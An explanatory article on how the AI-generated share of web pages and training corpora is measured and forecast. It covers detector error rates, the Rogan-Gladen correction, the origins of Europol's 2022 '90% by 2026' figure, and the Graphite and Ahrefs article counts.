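# Forecasting the AI-generated share of future training corpora

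## What the AI-generated share is and how it is measured

A language model is a program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of existing writing, much of it from the public web. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, people have used such models to write or rewrite a growing number of web pages. Developers who collect text to train the next model therefore also collect text generated by earlier models. The AI-generated share is the fraction of the collected text that came from those earlier models.

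Measurements and forecasts of the AI-generated share differ widely, partly because they count different things. Some count only AI-generated text, which a language model produced with little or no human writing. Others also count AI-assisted text, which a person partly wrote and a model partly drafted, rewrote or edited. They also differ in whether they cover recent pages or everything online.

### From web crawl to training corpus

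Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a corpus that can run to trillions of tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about 0.8 of an English word. The usual starting point for the corpus is Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose software visits the public web about once a month and adds each visit, or crawl, to an open archive that goes back to 2008. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that the archive lacks anything behind a login, inside an app or on a site that blocks crawlers, which excludes many large social media platforms.

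Developers then discard most of the archive. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data recipes, filtered a pool of 104 crawls from mid-2013 to late 2024. Its researchers dropped pages whose addresses contain blacklisted words, about 1% of the pool, and applied a series of simple rules to the text. Together these steps removed 76% of the pool, and an English-language filter removed another 2.5%. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the steps that follow such filtering, using the institute's previous model, OLMo 2. The developers removed duplicates, scored the remaining pages with a small quality classifier and kept the top 10%. They mixed those pages with academic papers, mathematical web pages and proofs, encyclopedia articles and code, and trained the smaller versions of the model on 4 trillion tokens of the mixture.

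So a page can be archived without ever reaching a model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a test case involving Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in a maze of machine-generated nonsense pages. Common Crawl captured 53 of the maze's pages in 2025. The researchers searched two of the crawls, which held 36 of the captures, and found only one maze page in FineWeb, a public pretraining corpus that draws on Common Crawl.

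Developers have practical reasons to know the AI-generated share. The web is the largest source of training text, so a change in how people write it affects the next generation of models. Visokay and colleagues expect that, if the AI-generated share keeps growing, future models could write less like people and more like earlier versions of themselves. Training on earlier models' output can also reduce a model's quality or diversity, which researchers call model collapse. And because the stock of usable human text is finite, a developer who is running short needs to know how much of each new crawl is new human writing. Developers could use only crawls up to 2022, but their models would then learn nothing from the web about later years.

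### Three shares that news reports mix up

The share of new pages is the percentage of pages published in a given period that contain AI-generated or AI-assisted text. The share of archived pages is the same percentage among all pages in one crawl, old and new. The share of the training corpus is the percentage of tokens in a training set that are AI-generated, after the developer has filtered the text and added any synthetic text it deliberately generated.

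A small example shows how far apart these can lie. Take a crawl of 1,000 pages, of which 800 date from before ChatGPT and contain no AI text at all. The other 200 are new, and language models wrote 100 of them. Half of the new pages are then AI-written, and a tenth of the archived pages are. Put generally:

share of archived pages = (new fraction of the crawl × AI share of new pages) + (old fraction × AI share of old pages)

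The last term is close to zero, so the archived share can never rise much above the fraction of the crawl that is new. It also lags behind the AI-generated share of new pages. If that share stayed at 50% for years, the archived share would keep climbing toward 50% as new pages replaced old ones.

Suppose a developer filters the same crawl and keeps a quarter of the 900 human pages and half of the 100 AI pages, perhaps because the AI pages are tidy and fluent. AI pages then make up 50 of the remaining 275, or 18%. If the filter instead keeps only a tenth of the AI pages and the same quarter of the human pages, they make up 10 of 235, or about 4%. Adding papers, encyclopedias and code from outside the crawl lowers either share, and adding text that the developer generates on purpose raises it again. The AI share of the final training corpus is what matters to anyone training a model, but outsiders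 can hardly observe it, and nearly every published estimate covers web pages instead.

The gap between new and archived pages also appears in real data. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran a detector over 10,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl's July 2026 crawl and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was over one-third. The Next Web reported the first figure in *Pew says 10% of the web now shows signs of AI authorship* (2026), while Slashdot's headline, *One-Third of Web Pages are Now Written With AI, Says Pew Research* (2026), wrongly applied the second to all web pages.

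Dividing 10 by 35, the exact percentage for the recent pages, suggests that pages from after ChatGPT's release make up roughly three tenths of the crawl. This is a rough estimate because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date in their code, and the Pew Research Center warns in its methodology notes that these are not a random subset of the web.

### Generated or assisted, pages or tokens

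Whether a text counts as AI-generated depends on how much model editing the definition allows. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) scores detectors on 24 public test sets, which count a human text as AI prose once it has passed through a language model, however light the edit. In one set, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a leading commercial detector, applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. The two definitions conflict so often that the paper leaves Pangram unscored on human texts that a model had edited.

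Even with an agreed definition, software has trouble distinguishing human, AI-edited and AI-generated text. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compares three methods on the same texts. All three separated human from AI-generated text with at least 92.8% accuracy. Two versions of EditLens, a detector that grades the degree of editing, were 66% and 78% accurate at separating AI-edited from AI-generated text. The third method was 93% accurate on that task, but only 70% accurate at separating human from AI-edited text.

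Counting uncertain verdicts as AI also produces more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, so every detection was an error. Errors were very rare when only a plain "AI" verdict counted. GPTZero's error rate rose tenfold when "mixed" and lower-confidence verdicts also counted, and Pangram's rose sharply once "mixed" verdicts counted. A study that reports AI-generated and AI-assisted text as one number therefore takes on most of its detector's uncertainty.

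Counting pages is also a poor substitute for counting tokens. It gives a 100-word notice the same weight as a 5,000-word guide, and an article with some machine-written paragraphs the same weight as one written entirely by a model. One of the test sets that Visokay and colleagues used contains 258 English texts that people wrote with current language models, and the models produced a median of 77% of the tokens. A page count would score the median text as fully AI-generated, while a token count would score it as about three-quarters AI-generated. *MixDetect* (2026) presents a detector that scores editing word by word, then summarizes how widespread and how heavy the edits are in a text. Running such a tool on a crawl would come closer to measuring the AI-generated share of a training corpus than counting pages does.

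Measurements usually exclude very short pages. Visokay and colleagues scored only pages with at least 500 characters of running text, which were 58% of everything Common Crawl captured from 2019 to 2026.

### How detectors work

A detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to have come from a language model. Most detectors belong to one of two families.

Trained classifiers learn to tell AI text from human text using labelled examples. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes how Pangram Labs trained its own. Training began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, when there was little AI text that could be mislabelled as human. For some of these, language models wrote a "mirror", a text with closely matching content, so that the classifier had to learn from the manner of writing rather than the subject.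 Adding more random pairs soon stopped helping, because nearly all of them were too easy to teach the classifier anything. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier on the remaining human documents, had models write mirrors of those it wrongly flagged as AI, and trained it again on the harder set. Their main aim was to keep the rate of such false positives low.

Zero-shot methods need no labelled examples. They rely on the tendency of language models to choose words that other language models also find probable. The basic measure is perplexity, which is how improbable each token of a text is, on average, to a model given the preceding tokens. Human writing tends to have higher perplexity than machine writing. On its own, the measure fails easily because an odd request produces odd text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls this the capybara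 problem, after a ChatGPT passage about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without access to the request, a detector gives the passage a high perplexity and classifies it as human.

Their method, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second, closely related model. The first model scores the actual text, which gives the perplexity. The second model reads the same text and at every position makes its own prediction of the next token, and the first model scores those predictions. The average is the cross-perplexity, an estimate of how surprising any machine's choices would be at that point in that text. The score is the ratio of the logarithms:

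Binoculars score = log perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

A low Binoculars score means that a text's words are about as predictable as a machine's would be, or more so. The method flags a text as machine-written if it scores below 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, even though its perplexity was well above the average for human text.

Zero-shot methods do not need retraining for each new model, but that advantage has shrunk. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) used Binoculars to identify websites that consist mostly of AI text. In 2025 it worked well on sites they made with the website builder Wix. After Wix overhauled its builder in September 2026, their system missed all 67 new sites they made with it. The typical score had risen from 0.86 to 0.97, which suggests human writing. The system also missed sites they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3. Pangram correctly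 classified all 1,320 sampled pages, half from the new Wix sites and half from 2014.

Another, more recent option is to ask a leading general-purpose model whether a machine wrote the text. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works at Pangram Labs, found that Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram 4.1. Of 9,687 human documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

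The stronger detectors are expensive to run on web-scale samples. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents, averaging about 750 words, at $376 with Pangram 4.1 and $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol. At those rates, five million pages of that length would cost about $1.9 million or $135,000. Studies of the whole web therefore tend to run free, open detectors on their own hardware, either Binoculars or a smaller open version of Pangram, and accept larger errors.

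### Sensitivity, false positives and the Rogan-Gladen correction

A detector's sensitivity is the fraction of AI-written texts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written texts it wrongly flags. Each detector scores a text and flags it if the score passes a chosen threshold. A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more AI-written texts. On RAID, a large public test set, tightening Binoculars' threshold to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to 1% raises the fraction of AI texts it misses from 20% to 27%, according to figures that He and Govindan collected.

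Both rates depend heavily on the text. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three commercial detectors on passages by three leading models. When the models received a plain request, the detectors missed 1% or less of the passages. When Epoch AI had the models imitate a particular author, the detectors missed 10% to 18%, and Pangram missed a quarter of the imitated scientific writing. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 caught only about a third of AI-written mathematical proofs when it received the text of a PDF. Length also matters. On one data set, Binoculars missed 4% of texts of 256 tokens and 20% of texts of 128 tokens.

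False positive rates vary just as much, and detectors are prone to false positives on web pages. Visokay and colleagues set the open Pangram model's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a test set, then ran it on crawls from before 2022, when the web held almost no AI text. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mix English with another language. These were almost certainly errors, since the commercial Pangram 4 flagged 2 of 20,100 pages from the same period, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. The false positives clustered within websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. Pangram's documentation for an earlier commercial version warns of errors on lists, tables of contents and templated writing, all of which are common on the web.

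The share of pages that a detector flags is therefore different from the prevalence, the true share of AI-written pages. If the two error rates are known, simple algebra leads from one to the other. Flags come from AI pages that the detector catches and from human pages that it gets wrong, so

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence and dividing gives

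prevalence = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, applied it to scientific papers. They took the false-positive rate from papers dated 2020 to 2022 and set the sensitivity to 1, assuming that their detectors missed almost nothing.

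The share of web pages that a detector flags has to be corrected for the detector's errors to estimate the AI-generated share. Visokay and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 4.5% on English-only pages and found a sensitivity of 0.72 for the open Pangram model on RAID. If a detector with those error rates flags 20% of pages, the estimated AI-generated share is (0.20 − 0.045) ÷ (0.72 − 0.045), or about 23%. In a sample of 1,000 pages, it would correctly flag about 165 of the 230 AI pages and wrongly flag about 35 of the 770 human pages, for a total of 200.

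| Flagged share | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 0.72 | 23% |
| 20% | 1% | 0.72 | 27% |
| 20% | 4.5% | 0.90 | 18% |

The variations in the table reflect choices that a careful analyst could get wrong. The 1% is the false-positive rate on test-set text, before Visokay and colleagues checked it against real pages. The 0.90 is the sensitivity they would have used had they kept test texts that closely resemble the detector's training data. Removing those texts lowered the sensitivity from 0.899 to 0.725, and they estimate that keeping them would have understated prevalence by roughly 20%. The same flags can therefore give any estimate from 18% to 27%, depending on the texts an analyst uses to calibrate the detector.

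Sensitivity is harder to measure than the false positive rate. Old crawls contain plenty of pages that are certainly human, but nobody has a set of ordinary web pages that are certainly AI-written, so analysts take the sensitivity from test sets and hope that it carries over. The correction divides by the difference between the two rates, so a poor detector magnifies errors in the flagged share. With a difference of 0.675, a one-point error in the flagged share becomes a 1.5-point error in the prevalence. On non-English pages, the open Pangram model has a sensitivity of only 0.363, and the same error grows to at least 2.75 points.

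Uncorrected trends understate growth in the AI-generated share. At a sensitivity of 0.72 and a false-positive rate of 4.5%, each additional point of true prevalence adds only 0.675 points to the flagged share. Misses and false alarms cancel out when the detector flags about 14% of pages. Below that level the raw count overstates prevalence, and above it the raw count is too low. If sensitivity also drops over the years, as it did for Binoculars with the models of 2026, the flagged share can level off while the true share is still rising. The detector therefore needs to be checked before an apparent plateau is treated as a fact about the web.

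The correction makes the estimated total more accurate, but not the labels on individual pages. He and Govindan give the standard warning about this. If 5% of 10,000 pages are AI-written and a detector catches all of them with a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 500 AI pages and 95 of the 9,500 human ones, so about one in six of its 595 flags is wrong. With the error rates of the open Pangram model on English-only pages, it would flag 360 AI pages and about 430 human ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. The correction would still recover the 5%, but a list of the flagged pages, or a description of the kinds of sites they come from, would mostly reflect human writing.

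## The 2022 forecast that 90 percent of online content would be synthetic by 2026

The most quoted figure for the AI-generated share comes from a report on deepfakes, not from a detector or a sample of pages. Deepfakes are recordings or images made or altered with AI so that people appear to say or do things they never did. Europol, the European Union's law enforcement agency, released the report on 28 April 2022, according to eucrim's *Europol Report Criminal Use of Deepfake Technology*. ChatGPT came out seven months later.

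The figure appears in one sentence of Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), which attributes it to unnamed experts: "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated by 2026".

### What Europol predicted

Immediately after the forecast, the Europol report defines synthetic media as media "generated or manipulated using artificial intelligence". A real video with one face altered by AI therefore counts, as does an entirely generated video. The report is about sound and video, but the forecast covers "online content" without naming any medium. Europol did not state whether it meant everything online in 2026 or only what people published around then, or whether to count files, words, hours or views.

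The forecast is much harder to meet if it covers all online content rather than only new content. A 90% share of new content requires nine AI items for each one that a person publishes. A 90% share of all content would have required AI systems to publish, in less than five years, nine times as much as everything people had posted since the web began that was still online.

Taken literally, the sentence is almost impossible to refute. "As much as" sets an upper limit, and "may" makes that limit only a possibility, so a measured share of 5% would be consistent with it. The sentence is a prediction only without these qualifiers, which most readers dropped.

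Europol's Innovation Lab based the report on desk research, consultations and three foresight exercises, in which more than 80 law enforcement specialists identified the trends they expected to affect their work until 2030. None of this involved counting content. The report's only support for the 90% figure is a footnote, without a page number, to *Deepfakes: The Coming Infocalypse*, a 2020 book by Nina Schick, an author and consultant on technology and politics.

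### The forecast before and after Europol

Schick also attributed the number to others, citing "some experts" in an undated article for the accountancy body ICAEW that seems to be from 2020. The prediction there covered video only: 90% of online video would be synthetic within five to seven years. She allowed that this might be ambitious. Five to seven years from 2020 is 2025 to 2027, and Europol's 2026 is the midpoint, which may explain the date. According to her biography on the website of SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, the book predicts that AI will generate over 90% of online content by 2030.

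She gave a similar forecast in April 2021 on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2021, *Nina Schick on disinformation and the rise of synthetic media*). She said some experts she had spoken to thought up to 90% of audiovisual content online would be synthetic by the end of the decade. She called it a "punchy stat" and stood by the direction more than the number. Two months earlier, she had told the marketing writer Mark Schaefer that within five to seven years it would become increasingly evident that AI wholly or partly generates all the content people engage with (Schaefer, 2021, *The hope and peril of synthetic content*).

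After Europol's report she brought the date forward. At a public relations conference in November 2022 she mentioned the prediction of 90% by 2030 and said she thought 2026 was more accurate. The trade magazine Communicate's account of the talk, *CIPR Conf 2022* (2022), cites Europol's report as support for her view, but this was circular because Europol's only source for the number was her own book. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, she moved the date to 2025. PetaPixel's *90% of Online Content Could be Generated by AI by 2025* (2023) quotes her telling Yahoo Finance that 90% of online content might be AI-generated by then. At a panel that month, according to RightsTech's *CES* (2023), she projected that 90% of content might be AI-generated "at least in part".

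| Source | Date | Content covered | Share | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schick | probably 2020 | online video | 90% | five to seven years |
| Schaefer | February 2021 | all content people engage with, wholly or partly AI | 100% | five to seven years |
| Wiblin and Harris | April 2021 | audiovisual content online | up to 90% | end of the decade |
| Europol | April 2022 | online content, generated or manipulated | as much as 90% | 2026 |
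| Communicate | November 2022 | online content | 90% | 2026 |
| PetaPixel | January 2023 | online content | 90% | 2025 |
| RightsTech | January 2023 | content that is at least partly AI | 90% | 2025 |

Except in Schaefer's interview, the share stays near 90% while nearly everything else about the forecast changes. If the number had come from a model of how fast AI content was growing, it should have changed when the forecast moved from video to all content or from 2030 to 2025.

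Schick argued that AI makes content much cheaper and easier to produce, so people will use it to produce far more. This is a sound reason to expect a rising share, but it does not support any particular percentage. The share also depends on how much people continue to publish without AI and how much of the AI-generated content they put online.

Some of the people who repeated the forecast had a commercial interest in the subject. Schick's SAG-AFTRA biography lists her as an adviser to Synthesia, which sells AI video generation, and Truepic, which sells technology for authenticating media. Truepic's *Experts Now Suggest 90% of Digital Content Will be Synthetic by 2025* attributes the number to experts in general. Synthesia's chief executive, Riparbelli (2025), recalled in *The chaotic future of AI video is coming soon* that in about 2020 he had predicted AI would generate 95% of internet content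 by 2025. He conceded that the present share was hard to measure and expected to get close to 95% "in the coming years". Schick praised Synthesia on the podcast just before she gave the 90% figure, but she did not name her experts there, so it is unknown whether Riparbelli was one of them.

### How the number travelled

The qualifiers began to disappear as soon as journalists picked up Europol's report. Harrison quoted the sentence accurately in *Experts*, an article for the news site Futurism, but under a headline stating that 90% of online content "Will Be AI-Generated by 2026". The headline dropped "may" and "as much as", and replaced a definition that included manipulated media with "AI-generated". The market research firm eMarketer kept the hedge in *Navigating the AI content boom* but called the source a "study by Europol", which suggests that Europol had studied the question.

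Few people seem to have checked the source of the 90 percent figure. Klein (2024), in *Sourcing Truth*, looked into it after a reader challenged its use in his newsletter. He had taken it from Futurism, which had taken it from Europol, and a law enforcement agency had seemed to him a respectable source.

By October 2025, Europol's 2022 forecast was being used as a benchmark for real data. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* compared a count of new articles, made by the search marketing firm Graphite, with a 2022 Europol report that "estimated that 90% of online content would be generated by AI by 2026". Axios omitted that Europol had attributed the estimate to experts, given 90% as an upper limit and included manipulated media. It also applied a remark from a report about fake videos to written articles. In September 2026, a commentary by Monica Attard for the University of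 Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) gave Europol's figure as 92% in one paragraph and 90% in another. It also dated the forecast to ChatGPT's arrival, although Europol had made it before anyone outside OpenAI could use the chatbot.

### Other forecasts made without measurement

Futurists and consultants made similar forecasts in the same years. Hvitved (2022), in *What if 99% of the metaverse is made by AI?*, reported that Timothy Shoup, a colleague at the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, would bet on AI generating 99% to 99.9% of the internet's content by 2025 to 2030 if OpenAI's language model GPT-3 "gets loose". Hvitved called forecasting a particular percentage "a futile exercise". Nobody defined "gets loose", so if the share stays low, Shoup can say the condition was never met. Tech Newsday's *AI content to dominate online landscape by 2030* (2023) nevertheless opens with the institute's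 experts "predicting" that AI content could reach 99.9%, and mentions the scenario only afterwards.

The consultancy Gartner has published several forecasts about synthetic data, which differs from AI text on the web in that developers produce it deliberately to train or test other systems. In *Is Synthetic Data the Future of AI?* (2022), a question-and-answer page with its analyst Alexander Linden, the firm estimated that synthetic data would "completely overshadow real data in AI models" by 2030. Linden defined synthetic data very broadly, to include simulated financial markets, artificial examples for checkout systems, data augmentation (making altered copies of real examples) and anonymised records, such as bank customer files with the names replaced.

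A year later, Gartner (2023) predicted that 60% of data for AI would be synthetic by 2024, up from 1% in 2021. The announcement gives no unit for "data" and no source for the 1%, so nobody outside the firm can check whether the prediction came true.

One could test the 2030 forecast for language models by reading "overshadow" as "more than half of the tokens" and checking whether developers had deliberately generated over half of the training corpus. Anyone could check this for developers who publish their data recipes, as the Allen Institute for AI does. Only the companies know the share for the largest commercial models.

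Gartner's forecasts also show how much a predicted share depends on what is being counted. *Generative AI among the top tech trends for 2022* (Bushell-Embling, 2021) reported the firm's prediction that generative AI would account for 10% of all data produced by 2025. Europol printed the 90% figure six months later. The two forecasts do not contradict each other, because "all data produced" presumably includes sensor readings, logs and backups, which are not online content. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) dropped the date, writing that if current trends continue, AI-generated data will "eventually" populate nearly all the sources on which developers train language models. Without a deadline, this prediction can never be proved wrong. It is also easy to satisfy, since a source with one AI-written page already contains AI-generated data.

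### Scoring the forecast in 2026

The forecast was far too high for web text. The Pew Research Center put the AI-generated share of the July 2026 crawl at 10% of all pages and just over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release. UTS reported that when Graphite repeated its count in early 2026, 50% of new articles were AI-generated. If the forecast meant all online content, it could not have come true in the July 2026 crawl, because only about three tenths of the pages date from after ChatGPT's release.

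The strongest argument for the forecast is that these measurements cover the wrong material. The 90 percent figure began as a claim about video, but the 2026 counts cover only text. Common Crawl also misses many large social media platforms, where images and video dominate. Definitions of synthetic media can be very broad, too. Synthesia's *The Future of (Synthetic) Media* (2023) counts a photo as synthetic if an Instagram filter has added bunny ears to a face. That standard could include a large majority of the pictures on some platforms, and Europol's "generated or manipulated" does not clearly exclude them.

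If a filter is enough to make content synthetic, though, the forecast was partly true when Europol published it, and it has little bearing on the text that developers collect for pretraining. The gaps in Common Crawl also do not all bias estimates in the same direction. Axios noted that some paywalled sites, whose articles are presumably human-written, block the crawler, so the archive may overstate the AI share of articles.

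The forecast still cannot be tested for the web outside the crawls. A test would need a random sample of everything people post on the large platforms, including what only logged-in users can see, and outsiders cannot draw one. It would also need a rule for how much manipulation makes content synthetic and a way to add up articles, photos and hours of video. Europol supplied neither, so even analysts with full access to every platform could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

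### What a testable forecast must specify

Anyone who forecasts the AI-generated share has to fix five things in advance.

- **Unit.** The forecaster must choose what to count, such as pages, tokens, files or views. One model-written guide of 5,000 words and nine human notices of 100 words make an AI share of 10% by pages and about 85% by words.
- **Population.** This is the set of things from which the share comes, for example new English-language pages or all pages in one crawl. "Online content" is too vague, because nobody has a list of it.
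- **Date.** "By 2026" could mean the first day of that year or the last. Naming a particular crawl settles the matter.
- **Threshold.** A forecast needs one for the share itself ("at least 90%" can fail, "as much as 90%" hardly can) and another for how much AI involvement makes an item count.
- **Method.** The forecaster should explain how the number came about, so that others can see which new evidence ought to change it, and how someone will later measure the outcome. For text, that means naming the detector and its version, and the texts for estimating its error rates.

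A testable version of the 2022 forecast might be that, in Common Crawl's last crawl of 2026, language models will have written more than half the words on at least 90% of the English-language pages with 500 or more characters of running text. That share would be estimated with a named detector and corrected for the detector's measured errors. The corrected estimate should come with a range, although the 2026 measurements are so far below 90% that no plausible correction would bring them up to that level.

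## Graphite's count of newly published articles

Graphite, a search marketing firm, has produced the kind of count that Europol's forecast lacked. The firm draws articles from a public archive, sets a threshold for calling one AI-generated, and tests its detectors on text of known origin. It published the first version in October 2025 and replaced it in May 2026. Both versions put the AI-generated share of new English-language articles at about half and show it levelling off after a steep rise.

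### The two studies

Graphite's October 2025 study, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, sampled random pages from Common Crawl and kept English articles of at least 100 words with a publication date between January 2020 and May 2025. Axios and a copy of the study on the website of KION, a Californian broadcaster, give the sample size as 65,000. Graphite has since changed the number on its own page to 43,000 without explaining why.

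Graphite split each article into 500-word chunks, ran them through a commercial detector called Surfer, and classified the article as AI-generated if Surfer labeled more than 50% of its content that way. By this count, AI-generated articles made up 39% of new articles a year after ChatGPT's release and overtook human-written ones in November 2024.

Surfer's errors make it doubtful that AI-generated articles overtook the others. It wrongly flagged 4.2% of the 15,894 articles in the sample that predate ChatGPT, and missed 0.6% of 6,009 articles that the researchers generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o. At those rates, if Surfer flagged exactly half of all articles, about 48% would be AI-generated. The flagged share would have to exceed 51.8% for AI-generated articles to outnumber the others. Graphite reported the flagged share without correcting for these errors.

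Graphite's May 2026 study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, ran three detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Copyleaks) on 55,400 articles dated January 2020 to March 2026. For each quarter, it averaged the shares of articles that the three detectors flagged.

| Period | AI-generated share of new articles |
|---|---|
| 12 months after ChatGPT's release | 35.9% |
| 24 months after | 48% |
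| First quarter of 2025 | 49.6% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 50.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 49.9% |

The share rose by 36 percentage points in the first year, 12 in the second and about 2 in the 16 months after that. The estimate for November 2024 is now 48%, so it no longer shows AI-generated articles overtaking human-written ones, the finding that gave the first study its title. The share passed 50% a year later, but by less than the sampling error. About 39,700 of the articles date from after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 3,000 a quarter, so each quarterly figure has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way.

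The new figures are on average 3.3 points lower than the old ones. Graphite attributes the difference to using three detectors instead of one. Surfer's higher false-positive rate accounts for about half of the gap. If half of all articles are AI-generated, the share of articles Surfer flags should be about 1.5 points higher than the average for the three newer detectors.

### Testing the three detectors

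To measure false positives, the researchers ran each detector on the 15,700 articles in their sample that predate ChatGPT. This is a good test because those articles passed the same filters as the later ones and have the same web formatting, which often causes detector errors. The test may overstate the errors. Graphite says these articles come from the March 2026 crawl, so if a publisher used a model to rewrite a 2021 article in 2025, a detector that correctly flagged it would be counted as wrong.

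To measure missed articles, the researchers had GPT-5 write 100-word summaries of articles published before November 2022. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then each generated 2,000 articles on the same topics from such summaries.

| Detector | False positives | Missed, GPT-5 | Missed, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Missed, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.35% | 3.5% | 0.35% |
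| Copyleaks | 1.8% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| GPTZero | 1.4% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Correcting the latest share for the average of these errors lowers it only from 49.9% to 49.6%. But the correction assumes that real AI-generated articles are as easy to catch as the test articles, which no person had edited. Epoch AI's tests with imitated authors suggest that detectors can miss 10% or more of AI-generated text. The true share would be about 55% if Graphite's detectors caught 90% of the AI-generated articles on the web, and about 62% if they caught 80%.

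Detectors also disagree more about real articles than these small error rates suggest. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero scored 500 newspaper articles that an older version of Pangram had flagged, and it classified 108 of them as human. Either GPTZero misses far more real AI-generated articles than it did in Graphite's test, or Pangram wrongly flagged many articles that journalists wrote themselves. The two detectors also disagreed on 19 of 105 articles in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the sources that AI search engines cite.

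### Which publishers the selection rules favour

Graphite sampled only pages whose code contained article markup, a label that identifies the page as an article to search engines. Website software often adds this label automatically. For example, Yoast's search optimisation plugin for WordPress, a popular system for running websites, generates article markup. According to Yoast's *Date appears in search results*, the plugin also adds the publication date, which Graphite required too. A site with such a plugin can therefore meet both requirements automatically, while a simple page coded by hand may meet neither.

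The rules thus favour publishers who want search traffic, and those publishers have the most to gain from cheap articles. The rules also exclude forums, homepages and category pages. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* (2026) attributes most of the gap between Graphite's figure and the Pew Research Center's lower ones to this difference in samples. Visokay and colleagues found AI-generated or AI-edited text on 29.5% of archived .com pages in August 2026, against about 6% of .edu and .gov pages, so a sample that leans toward commercial sites will give a higher share than the whole web.

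Sampling by page also gives prolific sites more weight. A content farm with 10,000 articles in the archive is 10,000 times as likely to supply any given article in the sample as a blog with one.

The sample may also be biased toward articles that stay online. If it all came from the March 2026 crawl, an article from 2023 was counted only if it had lasted three years, while one from early 2026 had to last only a few weeks. Mass-produced articles may well disappear faster than others, because owners abandon sites that earn nothing. In that case the sample understates the AI-generated share in the early years, and the real share rose faster and levelled off sooner than in Graphite's series.

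### How much the threshold changes the headline

Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, published a headline figure far above Graphite's. *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (Law, 2025) reports that the company ran its own detector on 900,000 English-language pages, each from a different website, that its crawler first found in April 2025. The detector found some AI-generated text on 74.2% of them. It classified 25.8% as purely human and only 2.5% as purely AI-generated.

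Law also published the size of most of the groups in between. Adding these sizes up from the top shows what the headline figure would have been under other thresholds.

| Minimum for counting a page as AI | Share of the 900,000 pages |
|---|---|
| Any AI-generated text | 74.2% |
| More than 10% of the text | 64.4% |
| More than 40% | 38.5% |
| More than 70% | 18.0% |
| All of the text | 2.5% |

The same detector, run on the same pages, can therefore give an AI-generated share anywhere from 2.5% to 74.2%, depending on the threshold. Graphite's threshold of half the text falls within Law's group of pages with 41% to 70% AI-generated text. If pages are spread evenly across that group, about 32% of Ahrefs's pages would count as AI-generated under Graphite's rule. The remaining gap with Graphite's 50% comes from the choice of pages and the detectors. Ahrefs included every kind of page and gave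 a content farm the same weight as a personal blog.

A single misread passage is enough to add a human-written page to the 74.2% or remove an AI-generated page from the 2.5%. Law gives no error rates, so nobody can apply the Rogan-Gladen correction. In another Ahrefs study, *AI-Generated Content Does Not Hurt Your Google Rankings*, Ong (2025) reported some AI-generated text on 86.5% of 600,000 pages that ranked in Google's top 20, a higher figure than for new pages. This is odd because search results presumably include many pages from before ChatGPT. Unless their owners have since revised most of them with AI, the detector is probably mistaking human writing for AI text.

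The threshold matters much less in Graphite's May 2026 study, because its detectors rarely found mixed text. Pangram detected AI-assisted passages in 1.9% of the articles, and GPTZero labelled 6.4% "mixed", whereas Ahrefs's detector put 71.7% of its pages between the two extremes. Graphite counted GPTZero's mixed articles as AI-generated. If it had counted them as human, its average for the period since ChatGPT's release would have been about 3 percentage points lower.

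Graphite's older data from search results were more sensitive to the threshold. Its 2024 white paper, *AI Content & Search*, reported that pages with more than 50% AI-generated text made up 12% of the results and pages with at least 90% made up 3%. Stefano Soatto, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a vice president at Amazon Web Services, told Axios that human and AI writing had become "a symbiosis more than a dichotomy". If he is right, no single threshold will give a satisfactory count.

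### Why the share stopped rising

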